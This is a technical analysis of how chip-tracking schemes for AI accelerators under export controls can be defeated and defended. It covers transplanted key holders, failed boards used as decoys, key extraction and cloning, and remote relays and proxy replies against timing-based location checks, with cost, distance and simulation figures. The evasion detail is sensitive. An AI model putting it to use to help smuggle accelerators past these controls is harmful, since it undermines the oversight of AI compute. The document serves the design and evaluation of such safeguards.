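Servers offer a precedent for recording which parts belong together. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the TPM standard, has defined a platform certificate, a signed file that links a computer's TPM to a list of its components. The manufacturer issues it when the computer leaves the factory. The list can include the make, model and serial number of each part, and the buyer can compare it with the delivered machine to see whether anyone swapped parts in transit. If someone later replaces a part, an authorised party can issue a supplementary certificate that records the new one.

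An accelerator's manufacturer could similarly certify that an identity key belongs with a particular compute die. This would be better than an ordinary registry entry because anyone could detect changes to the record by checking the manufacturer's signature.

But platform certificates protect a buyer who wants to know the truth and whose own software reads the serial numbers. The owner of a tracked accelerator, by contrast, can make the host report any serial number. A component list also shows only which parts were together when the manufacturer signed it, and they may have been swapped since. To work against a dishonest owner, the certificate should list the die's public key as well as its serial number. The verifier could then test the pairing directly by requiring both the key holder and the die to sign each challenge, instead of trusting the key holder to check it.

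TPMs also show how slowly optional protection spreads. The Trusted Computing Group did not design the first version of its standard to resist tampering with the board. The second version lets the processor and TPM encrypt and authenticate their messages, but according to a 2018 study that Harrison and colleagues cite, almost no TPM drivers used the feature. A rule that only required accelerators to support pairing could have the same result, so the rule should also require manufacturers to turn pairing on before sale.

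### Failed boards that still answer

A board can become a decoy without anyone moving its key holder. If the compute die or its memory fails but the key holder still works, the board keeps passing identity checks even though it has no usable accelerator. Pairing may not reveal this, because a die with faulty memory or broken calculating circuits may still be able to sign the key holder's random number.

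When the manufacturer replaces a failed accelerator under warranty, the registry may still count the old identity toward the site's total. If nobody has registered the replacement yet, the owner can send it abroad while the failed board answers in its place. Careful registration of replacements would prevent that, but a smuggler could still use failed boards for parts. A failed board could carry a key holder transplanted from a working accelerator and look right to an inspector. Its original key holder could go into a diverted accelerator whose die accepts any genuine key holder.

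The Illinois fleet gives an idea of how many such boards to expect. Cui and colleagues report that the centre replaced four of the A100s in 895 days because they would not start, and two of the H100s in 146 days because of memory faults that the GPUs could not repair. That is six replacements in about 1,340 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one GPU operating for one year), or 0.45% a year. At this rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would need about 450 boards replaced a year.

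The estimate rests on only six events, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 970 boards a year. The H100s alone give a rate above 800 a year, but from just two replacements. The centre's GPUs were also busy only about half the time, and a company that runs its accelerators harder may lose more of them. More importantly, the rate counts all replaced boards, including any that can no longer answer a challenge. A GPU that won't start may be unable to answer, depending on whether its key holder can run alone, while one with bad memory seems more likely to answer. If only the boards with memory faults kept a working key holder, they would make up a third of the total, or about 150 a year, and the owner would have about 750 after five years.

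Registries should therefore retire the identity of every accelerator that an owner replaces or scraps. A valid signature from a retired identity should then trigger an investigation. The manufacturer should also stop granting leases to that identity, so that its key holder can't keep another accelerator running.

The registry should not retire an identity on the owner's word, though, because the owner could declare a working accelerator dead and ship it abroad without further checks. It should wait until the manufacturer or an auditor has received the board and confirmed that it still carries the compute die, which is the part a smuggler wants. Avellar and Grunewald propose a return scheme for a different purpose, in which BIS would pick working chips at random and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The same offices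 could receive failed boards if they had secure storage and staff trained to recognise replicas. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would send them about nine failed boards a week.

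## Cloning: copying an extracted key into another device

Pairing makes a transplanted key holder stop signing when its compute die is missing, but it has no effect on a copied key. The hardware around the identity key runs the pairing test and any firmware checks, and none of that hardware is copied with the key. Whoever has the key can load it onto an ordinary server, which will sign every challenge along with whatever firmware statement the verifier expects, so the second device need not be an accelerator. If the verifier also requires a signature from the compute die, the owner has to extract two keys.

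### Extraction and copying

To extract the key, an attacker must either exploit a firmware flaw, which may expose every accelerator of the same model, or attack the hardware, which may ruin the device.

If a separate component holds the key, extraction may destroy only that component and leave the owner with a working accelerator. If the compute die holds the key and extraction destroys the die, the owner has a copy of the accelerator's identity but no working accelerator to smuggle. Such a method helps only someone who already has another, unregistered accelerator that needs an identity.

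Some methods may succeed only part of the time. Let *V* be the accelerator's value, *L* the cost of one attempt and *p* the chance that an attempt yields the key and leaves the accelerator working. If every failure ruins the accelerator, the average cost of each one that the owner can divert behind a clone is

(*L* + (1 − *p*) × *V*) / *p*

Suppose an accelerator is worth $30,000, an attempt costs $2,000, and a failed attempt destroys the accelerator. If 90% of attempts succeed, each usable clone costs about $5,600. If half succeed, each costs $34,000, which is more than the accelerator is worth.

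Failures also show up in the registry, because a ruined accelerator stops replying. In the Johor example, an owner with a 50% success rate would ruin 200 accelerators to divert another 200. The registry would then show 200 silent identities, the same number as if the owner had diverted 200 accelerators without copying any keys. To ruin no more than five, about a year of ordinary failures at that site, the owner would need roughly 98% of attempts to succeed. Making extraction unreliable is therefore very useful even if a designer can't make it impossible.

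Copying an extracted key, by contrast, takes almost no effort. A typical signing key is 32 to 48 bytes long, so the keys of 1,000 accelerators fit in less than 50 kilobytes. An ordinary server can also sign faster than a small security chip. If the verifier's time limit allows for the slower chip and a clone signs 5 ms faster, the clone can be up to 500 km farther away and still meet the limit, given the speed of light in fibre.

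The person who extracts a key may not be the person who uses the copy. A repair shop or previous owner could copy a key and sell it, and the chip's current owner might not know. A verifier who finds a clone therefore still doesn't know who is responsible.

### Keys for one device and keys for a product line

The value of extracting a key depends on how many devices use it. If each accelerator has its own key, the thief can impersonate only one, but if a whole product line shares a key, the thief can impersonate every accelerator in it, including those that belong to other people. Adding a serial number to each signed reply doesn't help, because anyone with the shared key can sign any serial number.

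Suppose extraction costs $100,000 each time. Cloning the 200 accelerators in Johor, which are worth $6 million, would cost $20 million if each had its own key. If they all shared a key, a single extraction would cover all 200 at $500 each. If someone published the key, later smugglers would pay nothing for extraction.

*TEE.fail*, a study by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security firm, demonstrated this kind of damage on a blockchain called Secret. Secret keeps its users' contracts confidential with one master key, which all of its validators (the computers that process the contracts) share. The researchers attacked a single validator and obtained the master key for the entire network.

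The manufacturer's own signing key would be worse to lose, because it can create identities as well as imitate them.

| Key that leaks | What the thief can imitate | What the verifier has to stop accepting |
|---|---|---|
| One device's identity key | That device | One identity |
| A key shared by a product line | Every device in the line, under any serial number | The whole line, honest owners included |
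| The manufacturer's signing key | Any number of devices that never existed | Every certificate that depends on it, unless a separate record shows which are genuine |

A registry that lists each device's public number limits the damage in the last case, since an invented device would not be on the list. A verifier who accepts any valid certificate lacks this protection.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use the safest of these arrangements. Each GPU has its own key, which *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes as "fused onto the GPU".

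### What Nvidia's design excludes

Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, written for customers of confidential computing, lists the attacks that the design should withstand. These include software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, attempts to return to old firmware or replay old data, and "basic physical attacks". The list excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. The example given of a basic physical attack is eavesdropping on the connections between the GPU and the rest of the server, which Nvidia counters with encryption. The white paper does not define "sophisticated", but reading a key out of the silicon almost certainly counts. An earlier Nvidia white paper on the H100 made the same distinction.

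The line suits the customers Nvidia had in mind. Temporary keys protect their data, and the GPU destroys those keys when it resets, so an attacker has little time to extract them. But the identity key is permanent, so an owner who wants to clone the GPU has years to work on it and can practise on others of the same model.

Advocates of tracking sometimes make stronger claims about key security than the manufacturer does. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and the location-check vendor GeoComply, describes the private key in an advanced chip as "unextractable". Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well the H100 protects its key.

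### Keys taken from server processors

Most public evidence about extraction comes from server processors with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that should keep a program's data secret even from the computer's operator. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that cloud services, blockchains, banks and defence contractors rely on such environments from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The makers promise protection against an attacker who has completely taken over the server's operating system. Chuang and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker also has the hardware, as the owner of a tracked accelerator does.

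They obtained a key that vouches for an Intel server processor's attestations. The machine had all its security updates, and Intel's attestation system rated it fully trusted. With that key they could forge attestations on any processor. They spent less than $1,000 on equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000. They also extracted signing keys from a program running in a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, but those keys belonged to the program and did not identify the processor.

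Neither Intel nor AMD treated the result as a fault to repair. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, states that such attacks are outside what its protections cover. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update could change the relevant part of current processors. An accelerator with a similar weakness would keep it for its whole service life.

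The study also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation, but without extracting a GPU's key. The researchers presented a genuinely signed attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from the machine the customer was using, which is a form of relaying. They could then run programs with no protection while passing Nvidia's check.

Intel's key became readable because the processor keeps some of its protected data in memory chips outside its own silicon. An identity key that stays on a GPU die and signs there would not be exposed this way, so the Intel result doesn't directly apply to it.

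Keeping the key in the die does not fully prevent extraction either, because the key's safety still depends on the firmware and circuits that can reach it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that recovered the secret from which each processor derives its attestation keys. That secret is a permanent part of the chip.

Neither study extracted a key from a GPU, so neither gives a price for doing it. Tee and Happel infer from laboratory methods that GPU keys could be extracted, but did not try it. The fall from $170,000 to under $1,000 is a reason to be cautious about any cost estimate, because an accelerator may stay in use for years after a designer has judged an attack too expensive.

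For their own field, Chuang and colleagues suggest that users check where a processor is, or accept only specific processors they know are in physically secure places. That works when a customer already trusts a data centre. In chip tracking it would be circular, because the verifier would have to know a chip's location to trust its key, and it needs the key to establish the location.

### Secrets made from manufacturing variation

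A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a number unique to one chip. A common kind uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way each time because of slight imbalances between their transistors. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip, and even the manufacturer can't choose it.

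The pattern is slightly different at every start, so the chip has to correct errors before it can use the result as a key. If each cell gives the wrong value 5% of the time, a 256-bit key read directly from 256 cells would be correct only about once in 500,000 starts. If the chip instead spreads each bit over 15 cells and takes the majority, a bit is wrong only when at least eight of its cells are, and the whole key fails about once in 21,000 starts. Practical designs use more efficient error-correcting codes based on the same principle.

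The advantage over fuses is that the key doesn't exist while the chip is off, which prevents some of the slowest attacks. Someone who examines an unpowered chip finds no stored key, and cutting into the chip may disturb the pattern.

But once the chip has worked out the key, it is an ordinary string of bits. A signature depends only on those bits and the challenge:

signature = Sign(key, challenge)

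The formula is the same whether the key came from fuses or from manufacturing variation. Even if the circuit that produces the key can't be cloned, an attacker who reads the key while the chip is signing can copy it as easily as any other key, and signatures made with the copy will match the certificate.

Attackers can sometimes imitate the circuit too. Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security warned in a conference talk that careful measurement can sometimes reproduce or approximate common memory-based PUFs, according to *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), a summary by the chip industry's trade association, SEMI. He proposed a "liveness" test that checks in software whether repeated measurements show the natural noise and drift of a real device. The summary gives no error rates. The test can't protect a key derived from a PUF, because error correction removes the noise that the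 test looks for. It could work only if the verifier received the raw measurements, as in schemes that fingerprint a running GPU.

### Erasing the key or destroying the chip

Sensors in a chip's casing can detect drilling, cutting or a broken seal, and the chip then erases its key before the intruder reaches it. After such a cloning attempt, the verifier can see that the accelerator has stopped responding.

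The sensors need power when the accelerator is unplugged, so the casing needs a battery. The chip must treat a dead battery as tampering, or an intruder could wait for it to run down. A chip can't reset fuses that the factory blew to store a key. To erase the key, it would have to blow the remaining fuses so that every bit reads the same.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference, argues that destroying the chip gives a stronger guarantee than erasing its secrets. An adversary with enough time can study or modify a surviving chip and perhaps recover secrets from its storage or while it is running. Destroying the chip also deprives a smuggler of a working accelerator, whereas erasing the key does so only if the accelerator needs the key to renew a lease.

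False alarms weigh against destruction. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, a false alarm rate of 0.1% a year would trigger the response in 100 of them. Destroying those boards would cost $3 million a year at $30,000 each, and the losses would add to the roughly 450 boards that would fail anyway. If the response were erasure instead, the manufacturer could examine each board and issue it a new identity, although that service would be a target for anyone wanting a genuine identity on the wrong board. Destructive devices also require permits and safety training and are subject to shipping rules, according to the BSides talk.

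Both responses require trusting whoever built them. Scher and Thiergart point out that another party could hide a backdoor in the casing or the security processor and use it to extract the private key. This risk matters most if rival states use the same hardware to check on each other.

### Revoking a stolen identity

Nobody can take back a copied key, but the verifier can stop accepting it. Mobile phone networks already do something similar. Every phone has an identification number, and according to IAPS, the network checks it against a central blocklist when the phone tries to register. The network rejects the phone if someone has reported it stolen.

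The blocklist works because a phone is little use without a network. An accelerator can keep computing without the verifier's approval, so revoking its identity ends the false replies from the approved site but doesn't stop the diverted accelerator. A lease makes revocation as effective as it is for phones, provided the compute die enforces the lease.

Before revoking a key, the verifier must also learn that it has leaked, and a well-made clone gives no sign of this. If 100,000 accelerators share the key, revoking it stops all of them from authenticating, so the verifier may hesitate even with good evidence of theft.

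After a revocation, the manufacturer may want to give an honest owner's accelerator a new key, which must not come from a secret the thief already has. AMD's server processors derive a different attestation key for each firmware version, so that an update after a flaw brings a new key. But all of these keys are derived from the secret that *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* recovered, so a thief who has that secret can also calculate the new key, and the update doesn't lock them out.

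### Counters and keys that change

A verifier can also make two users of the same key contradict each other. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a simple version for the encrypted connection between a server and its GPU. Each end counts the messages, so a recorded message fails if someone resends it, because the count has since increased.

In an identity check, the key holder would add one to a counter each time it signs and include the number in its reply. Suppose the owner copies the key when the counter stands at 500. The copy in Johor answers the next 300 challenges and reaches 800. If the original accelerator then contacts the verifier, its signed reply includes the number 501, which the verifier has already seen.

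A careful owner can avoid the contradiction by having the original sign 300 messages that nobody reads and then keeping the two counts synchronised. This takes some organisation, but it isn't urgent, so it doesn't need the fast link that a relay requires.

Changing the key itself is stronger, depending on where the new key comes from. In a weak design, the verifier sends a random number *r* with each check and the key holder calculates

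next key = Hash(current key, *r*)

where Hash is a one-way scrambling function. The original and the copy both start from the same key, so they will calculate the same next key if the owner passes *r* to both.

In a better design, the key holder generates a new key at random, signs the new public number with the old key, and sends it to the verifier, who then retires the old key. The copy and the original can't generate the same random key, so whichever renews first invalidates the other's key. If the copy renews first, any later message from the original reveals the cloning. Only one of them can keep a valid identity, unless the owner repeats the extraction or routes every request through the device with the valid key.

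Key renewal protects honest owners particularly well, because a key that a repair shop copied in March stops working once the accelerator renews it in April. It protects less against an owner who is willing to let the copy take over the identity permanently. The key holder also needs rewritable storage that is as secure as fuses. The verifier has to accept the previous key until the new one has worked once, because otherwise a lost message could lock out an honest accelerator.

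### Finding one key in two places

Timing can prove that a key exists in two devices, even if both sign perfectly. Suppose two landmarks are 5,000 km apart, and at nearly the same moment each challenges the same identity and receives a valid reply in 10 ms. Using the vacuum speed of light, the farthest that each signer can be from its landmark is

*d* = 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km

The radii of the two circles add up to 3,000 km, so the circles are at least 2,000 km apart and no single device can be inside both. Forwarding doesn't explain the result either, because sending a message to a distant signer and back would have taken longer than 10 ms.

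Two replies a minute apart are as conclusive as simultaneous ones, because an airliner flying at 900 km/h would need more than two hours to cross the 2,000 km gap. The landmarks' clocks need to agree only roughly, since each landmark times its own round trip.

In general, the circles stay apart when

*t*₁ + *t*₂ < 2*D* / *c*

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the two round-trip times, *D* is the distance between the landmarks and *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum. For landmarks 5,000 km apart, the two times must add up to less than about 33.3 ms.

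A slow network can't make an honest accelerator fail this test, since delay only makes the circles bigger and more likely to overlap. But a dishonest owner can add delay to pass the test. If the second device waits 14 ms before replying, its round trip takes 24 ms and its circle grows to 3,600 km. The circles now overlap, and one device could in theory have sent both replies. The verifier can counter this by refusing to serve any identity that doesn't reply quickly to at least one landmark.

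The test works only if someone compares the records. If the copy replies to a landmark run by one government and the original to a landmark run by another, each government will see a single accelerator behaving normally. Verifiers should therefore pool their logs, including failed and unexpected requests. IAPS suggests treating an infeasible reported location, such as the middle of an ocean, as a sign of manipulation. A second address for a known identity deserves the same attention.

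Large smuggling operations are more exposed to mistakes. If each of 200 diverted accelerators had an independent 1% chance per year of accidentally contacting the verifier, the chance of at least one doing so within a year would be about 87%. One duplicate would put the whole site under suspicion. In practice the chances are not independent, because the owner can put all 200 behind one firewall that blocks the verifier's addresses.

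This method never detects a copy if the other device with the same key doesn't reply, because the verifier has no second set of replies to compare.

Even with leases, the diverted accelerator may not have to contact the verifier itself. The owner can send its renewal request over a slow connection to the copy at the approved site, have the copy submit it, and send the new lease back. The copy answers the timed challenge itself, so the slow connection adds no delay that the landmark can measure. If the verifier grants only one lease per identity at a time, the owner can't run several accelerators on one stolen key, but the diverted accelerator keeps working.

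## Relaying: forwarding challenges to a genuine chip elsewhere

In relaying, the owner leaves a genuine chip intact and misdirects the verifier's challenge in one of two ways. Neither requires moving the part that holds the key or copying the key.

In a remote relay, as in the Johor example, a machine at the approved site forwards each challenge to the diverted accelerator, and the detour delays the reply. In a proxy reply, a genuine chip in Johor signs locally, but the owner uses its signature to vouch for other equipment, such as unregistered accelerators or a server abroad that does a customer's work. This reply arrives as quickly as a legitimate one, so timing can expose a remote relay but not a proxy reply. Detecting a proxy reply calls for binding, a technical link between the signature and the compute.

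### Distance bounding and the cuckoo attack

The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced distance-bounding protocols in 1993 to counter a middleman who passes messages between a verifier and a genuine device somewhere else. A signature does not stop him, because he can forward it unchanged. Brands and Chaum therefore had the verifier time an exchange of single bits. The device first commits to a string of secret random bits, so that it can't change them later. The verifier then sends one random bit, and the device immediately returns that bit combined with the next secret one. After many rounds, the device reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the exchange.

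If the genuine device is too far away to answer in time, the middleman has to guess. Each guess has an even chance of being right, so his chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is about one in a million. Signing, which is slow, happens after the timed rounds. In most proposals for tracking chips, by contrast, the landmark times the signature, so any variation in signing speed makes the check less precise.

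*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes the cuckoo attack on TPMs, the security chips in many computers. A user requests a report from her computer's TPM to check that the machine is safe. Malware on the computer forwards the request to a TPM in another machine, which the attacker owns. That TPM has a genuine certificate and returns an accurate report that its own machine is running the right software. The certificate proves only that a genuine TPM signed the report, not that the TPM is in her computer. She therefore trusts the infected computer and types in her secrets.

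The cuckoo attack combines both kinds of relay. The distant TPM adds delay, as a remote relay does, and attests to a computer it isn't part of, as a proxy does. Parno considered using distance bounding to detect the delay but found it infeasible because the TPMs of the time took half a second or more to identify themselves, and light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computed one signature.

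The verifier could subtract a long signing time if it were always the same, but it varied considerably, both on a single TPM and between brands. If it varied by 50 ms, a verifier who allowed for the slowest TPM would also accept a fast one at the end of a 5,000 km fibre. Cutting the computer's network connection would not have solved the problem either, because an attacker with physical control of a TPM could extract its key and give the malware a copy, turning the relay attack into a cloning attack.

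### The distance a verifier fails to notice

Let *T* be the acceptance threshold, meaning the slowest reply the verifier accepts, and let *T*min be the fastest honest reply. If a relay sends the challenge an extra distance *d* and brings the reply back, it adds 2*d* / *v* to the round-trip time, where *v* is the signal's speed. The relayed reply still passes if

*T*min + 2*d* / *v* ≤ *T*

so the longest relay that the verifier fails to notice is

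*d* = *v* × (*T* − *T*min) / 2

The difference *T* − *T*min is the timing slack. Each millisecond of slack lets a relay over about 100 km of fibre go undetected, or 150 km over a radio link at the vacuum speed of light. In the Johor example, an honest reply takes 3 ms, so a 10 ms threshold leaves 7 ms of slack, enough for a 700 km relay. A 30 ms threshold leaves enough for 2,700 km, which just reaches Shenzhen.

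The formula includes only the variation in the honest delay, not its length. A landmark 1,000 km from the site could therefore still detect a short relay through the site if honest replies always took the same time.

The formula covers only relays that pass through the approved site. If the owner can send the challenge straight from the landmark to the diverted accelerator, the ordinary distance bound applies instead. Suppose the site is 500 km north of the landmark and the diverted accelerator is 500 km south of it. Replies from the two places take equally long, so the relay passes even if the verifier allows no slack. The verifier can largely prevent this by putting the landmark at the edge of the site.

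### The 5G CATS simulation

Rajaraman and colleagues applied the formula to 5G CATS, their November 2026 design for a 5G radio inside the accelerator's package. Their landmark is the base station of a private 5G cell at the approved site. A licensed carrier runs the cell, so the landmark is outside the control of the accelerator's owner, though the owner still controls the power supply and the airwaves around the accelerator.

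The results come from simulation, and nobody has tested the design on real hardware. The researchers simulated 20 cells, each with a single accelerator 300 m from the base station, a clear line of sight and no other traffic, and ran 1,000 checks in each. They set *T* at the 99.9th percentile of honest replies and modelled a relay as a fixed fibre delay on the accelerator's side of the radio link.

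The comparison covers two ways of running the cell. Default 5G is the service most public cells provide, designed for moving large amounts of data. The 5G CATS cell gives devices more frequent chances to transmit, using settings from a low-latency service intended for jobs such as remote surgery.

| | Default 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Median honest reply | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
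| Acceptance threshold | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Timing slack (from unrounded times) | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Longest hidden relay, by the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length from which every reply was late | 2,000 km | 300 km |

With default 5G, the formula gives almost twice the distance at which the simulated verifier rejected every relayed reply. The formula describes the worst case, in which a relayed reply is as fast as the fastest honest one, but only 2 of the 20,000 honest replies were that fast. Measured from the first percentile instead, the slack is 29.15 ms for default 5G and 2.51 ms for 5G CATS, which is still more than a tenfold difference.

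The slack under default 5G comes mostly from waiting. A device must request permission before transmitting, and it can transmit only in fixed windows that occur every 10 ms. A relayed reply that is a few milliseconds late therefore often goes out in the same window as an honest one. A 750 km relay should have added 7.5 ms but raised the median by less than 1 ms. The verifier rejected only 0.4% of replies at 1,000 km, but 51% at 1,500 km.

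Under 5G CATS, windows come every 1.25 ms, and each kilometre of relay added about 10 microseconds, the same as in plain fibre. The verifier rejected 1% of replies at 50 km, 27% at 150 km and 99% at 250 km. Reserving transmission time for each accelerator in advance would be a further improvement. In a 20-round trace, requesting permission to transmit took 2.27 ms of a 3.65 ms median, but the simulator could not model reserved slots.

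### Many checks instead of one

Even a relay short enough to pass some checks can fail suspiciously often. In the simulated data, the 5G CATS rule of 9 misses in 1,000 rounds flagged 14 of 20 accelerators behind a 50 km relay and all 20 behind a 100 km relay, in a median of 374 rounds. At 300 km and beyond, it flagged all 20 within 9 rounds. It flagged no honest accelerators.

The rule is weakest at 50 km because those accelerators missed 0.95% of rounds, barely above the 0.9% that triggers a flag. Detection time depends on how often the verifier checks, which the design does not specify. At one check a minute, 374 rounds take a little over six hours, but at one a day they take more than a year.

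Permanently locking each accelerator after its first late reply would have disabled 9 of the 20 honest accelerators under default 5G and 11 under 5G CATS. The faster radio did not help because the threshold was also tighter. We would expect roughly this many by chance, because if one honest reply in 1,000 is late, an accelerator has about a 63% chance of at least one late reply in 1,000 rounds.

These counts are less certain than they look because Rajaraman and colleagues applied each rule after simulating the round trips and set the thresholds from the same data. They acknowledge that 20 runs cannot confirm how often the rule would wrongly flag honest owners in practice.

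The verifier could also use the fastest of several replies. Under 5G CATS, half of all honest replies arrived within 3.92 ms. If the verifier required at least one of 20 replies to be that fast, an honest accelerator would fail about once in a million attempts, provided the delays were independent. A relayed accelerator would also get 20 tries, but none could arrive sooner than the fastest honest reply plus the relay time. This would leave about 0.8 ms of slack, enough to hide a relay distance of roughly 80 km. Congestion weakens this method because 20 replies sent during the same busy minute may all be slow.

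### From simulation to a working site

Rajaraman and colleagues did not simulate thousands of accelerators sharing a cell, or accelerators without a clear line of sight. A real site might have both, and either could make honest replies less regular. But other features missing from the simulator should make replies faster, so the researchers don't claim that a real cell would do better or worse than the simulated one.

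The carrier's settings affect the possible distance of a hidden relay more than the verifier's distance does. Adding 1,000 km of fibre between the verifier and the 5G network raised the threshold from 5.72 to 15.95 ms but left the slack almost unchanged, at 2.62 ms. Lengthening the radio's time slots from 0.25 to 1 ms raised the estimated distance of a hidden relay from 260 to 973 km. A regulator who approved a site based on the 260 km figure would have to ensure that the carrier kept the 0.25 ms slots.

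The verifier also has to measure normal reply times at each cell before it can set *T*, and the researchers have not worked out how to stop the owner from interfering with this measurement. If the owner delayed replies by up to 5 ms during calibration and then stopped, the threshold could be 5 ms too high, enough to hide another 500 km of distance.

PowerCATS, an earlier design by two of the same researchers and others, sends the timed messages over power lines. If a check fails, it locks the accelerator by erasing a key the accelerator needs to start. Power lines are noisy, and their electrical properties change as equipment switches on and off, but the published model leaves out queueing and treats the error rate as constant. It therefore has no distribution of honest reply times from which to calculate the slack.

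Rajaraman and colleagues could still compare how far a verifier can be from the accelerator. They imagined an attacker 3,000 km from the verifier whose perfect link, at the vacuum speed of light, allows a reply in 20 ms. A verifier can detect that attacker only if its threshold for honest replies is below 20 ms. A 5G CATS verifier could therefore be up to 1,410 km from the accelerator, and a PowerCATS verifier only 291 to 619 km. Default 5G fails at any distance because its threshold is already 56 ms. The comparison doesn't clearly favour either design, because the PowerCATS figures come from a formula and the 5G ones from a simulation with scheduling delays.

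### Slack on the ordinary internet

Most tracking proposals use the accelerator's existing network connection. This saves the cost of a radio, but the timing of honest replies varies more because they cross the host's software and the public internet. If host software accounts for 1 ms of the fastest honest reply, an owner who replaces it with faster software can hide up to 100 km of extra distance to the chip. The calculation should therefore use the fastest reply the owner could achieve, not only the fastest one the verifier has seen.

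Internet round-trip times are also hard to predict from distance. In data that IAPS cites, the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. A threshold loose enough to pass every legitimate accelerator on such a route would barely limit relaying.

Nearby landmarks help because a short route usually has fewer routers and less room for detours. Earlier research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that fewer than 500 landmarks could locate chips fairly accurately worldwide. IAPS estimates that several dozen would be enough for the narrower task of showing that a chip is outside a restricted country. It would place a few in each region far from China and Russia, such as South America and Australia, and one in each major city in East Asia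 and Eastern Europe.

Adding landmarks cannot remove delays inside the data centre, because every message crosses the same host and local network. IAPS therefore recommends connecting landmarks directly to data centres' fibre, with as few routing devices in between as possible.

### Whether an attacker can only add delay

No reply can travel faster than light in a vacuum, but a reply can arrive with less delay than the verifier normally sees. The claim that an attacker can only add delay is therefore true only relative to the speed-of-light minimum, though it is often taken to apply to the verifier's usual delays as well.

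One way to beat them is to use dark fibre, installed cable that a customer leases and operates with its own equipment. A private line avoids congestion and can follow a straighter route. IAPS puts the price at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month for a single strand, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk. At the same rates, a 2,600 km line from Johor to Shenzhen would cost between about $160,000 and $2.4 million a month. That is expensive for 200 accelerators worth $6 million, but one line could serve thousands. An owner who already leases such a line would pay almost nothing extra.

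IAPS's example of a landmark in Osaka shows how much a more direct line could speed up a relay. The average one-way time from a data centre in Tokyo is 4.665 ms, which at fibre speed puts an accelerator there within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. The average from Shanghai is 24.24 ms, but Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a perfectly straight fibre would cut the one-way time to 6.8 ms. A threshold close to Tokyo's normal time would still catch a relay over that fibre, while one halfway between the two averages would not.

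A perfect radio link from Shanghai would take about 4.5 ms, slightly less than the honest reply from Tokyo. Real links are less direct, and switching between fibre and radio takes time, so IAPS doubts such a relay is feasible. IAPS found that most published studies implicitly assume the opponent has no private fibre, and it found no calculation of how much time an opponent could save.

Added delay can also help an attacker if the verifier estimates a position instead of setting an upper limit on distance. Some methods convert each delay into a likely distance and look for the point that fits best. In 2010 work described by IAPS, researchers moved such an estimate by up to 1,000 km just by slowing replies, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. If the verifier only sets upper limits, slow replies enlarge the area where the accelerator could be. AI Frontiers notes that this area could grow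 to cover the whole globe, which would itself alert a regulator.

The speed-of-light limit gives no protection if the landmark is compromised. The landmark could record a false time or release the random number before starting the clock. A head start of 26 ms would hide the whole detour from Johor to Shenzhen. A predictable random number would have the same effect, because the owner could obtain the signature in advance.

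In another study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Requiring quick replies to two separately managed landmarks would stop either one from approving a relay alone. Landmarks close to a restricted country give the tightest limits on a chip's location near the border, but they are easier for that country's agents to reach.

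### A live link and an intact chip

A remote relay works on an unopened accelerator because the owner wants the identity system to function normally. The right key holder signs with its own key, next to the right compute die, and the firmware report is accurate. Pairing tests succeed, tamper sensors detect nothing, and a search for duplicate keys finds only one copy. Renewing the key regularly doesn't help, because the diverted accelerator renews it over the relay. If the owner later brings the accelerator back to Johor, an inspector will find no marks on it.

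Relaying requires a connection that works at every check, because a stored signature is not valid for a fresh challenge. The verifier can make this harder by checking at unpredictable times, as the 5G CATS design does. A connection outage longer than a lease also stops the diverted accelerator, whereas a transplanted or cloned key at the approved site would keep answering challenges.

The link carries very little data. The simulated 5G CATS reply was 103 bytes long, so 200 accelerators checked once a minute would send about 30 megabytes of replies a day, too little to detect by looking for unusual traffic volumes. IAPS suggests tracing the messages' route with help from internet providers and the exchanges where networks meet. This could expose a relay over public networks but would be much less useful against a private line that none of those providers operates.

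### Proxy replies

A proxy reply takes no detour, so the verifier has no extra delay to detect. Suppose the owner in Johor has 800 registered accelerators there and 200 unregistered ones in Shenzhen. The verifier won't challenge the Shenzhen chips because it doesn't know they exist. If those chips need leases, the owner can have the Johor chips request extra ones and forward them to Shenzhen, even over a slow link.

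Relaying a challenge to obtain a lease works only if another accelerator can use that lease. In the 5G CATS design, the verifier signs a lease that names the accelerator's identity and the round it has just passed, so an accelerator that checks the identity would refuse a lease issued to another. The verifier also has to check that each reply was signed by a different identity, or 800 accelerators could answer for 1,000.

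A cloud customer may similarly receive a genuine signature from a GPU in Malaysia while the work runs on a different machine elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this type of proxy reply with a borrowed GPU attestation.

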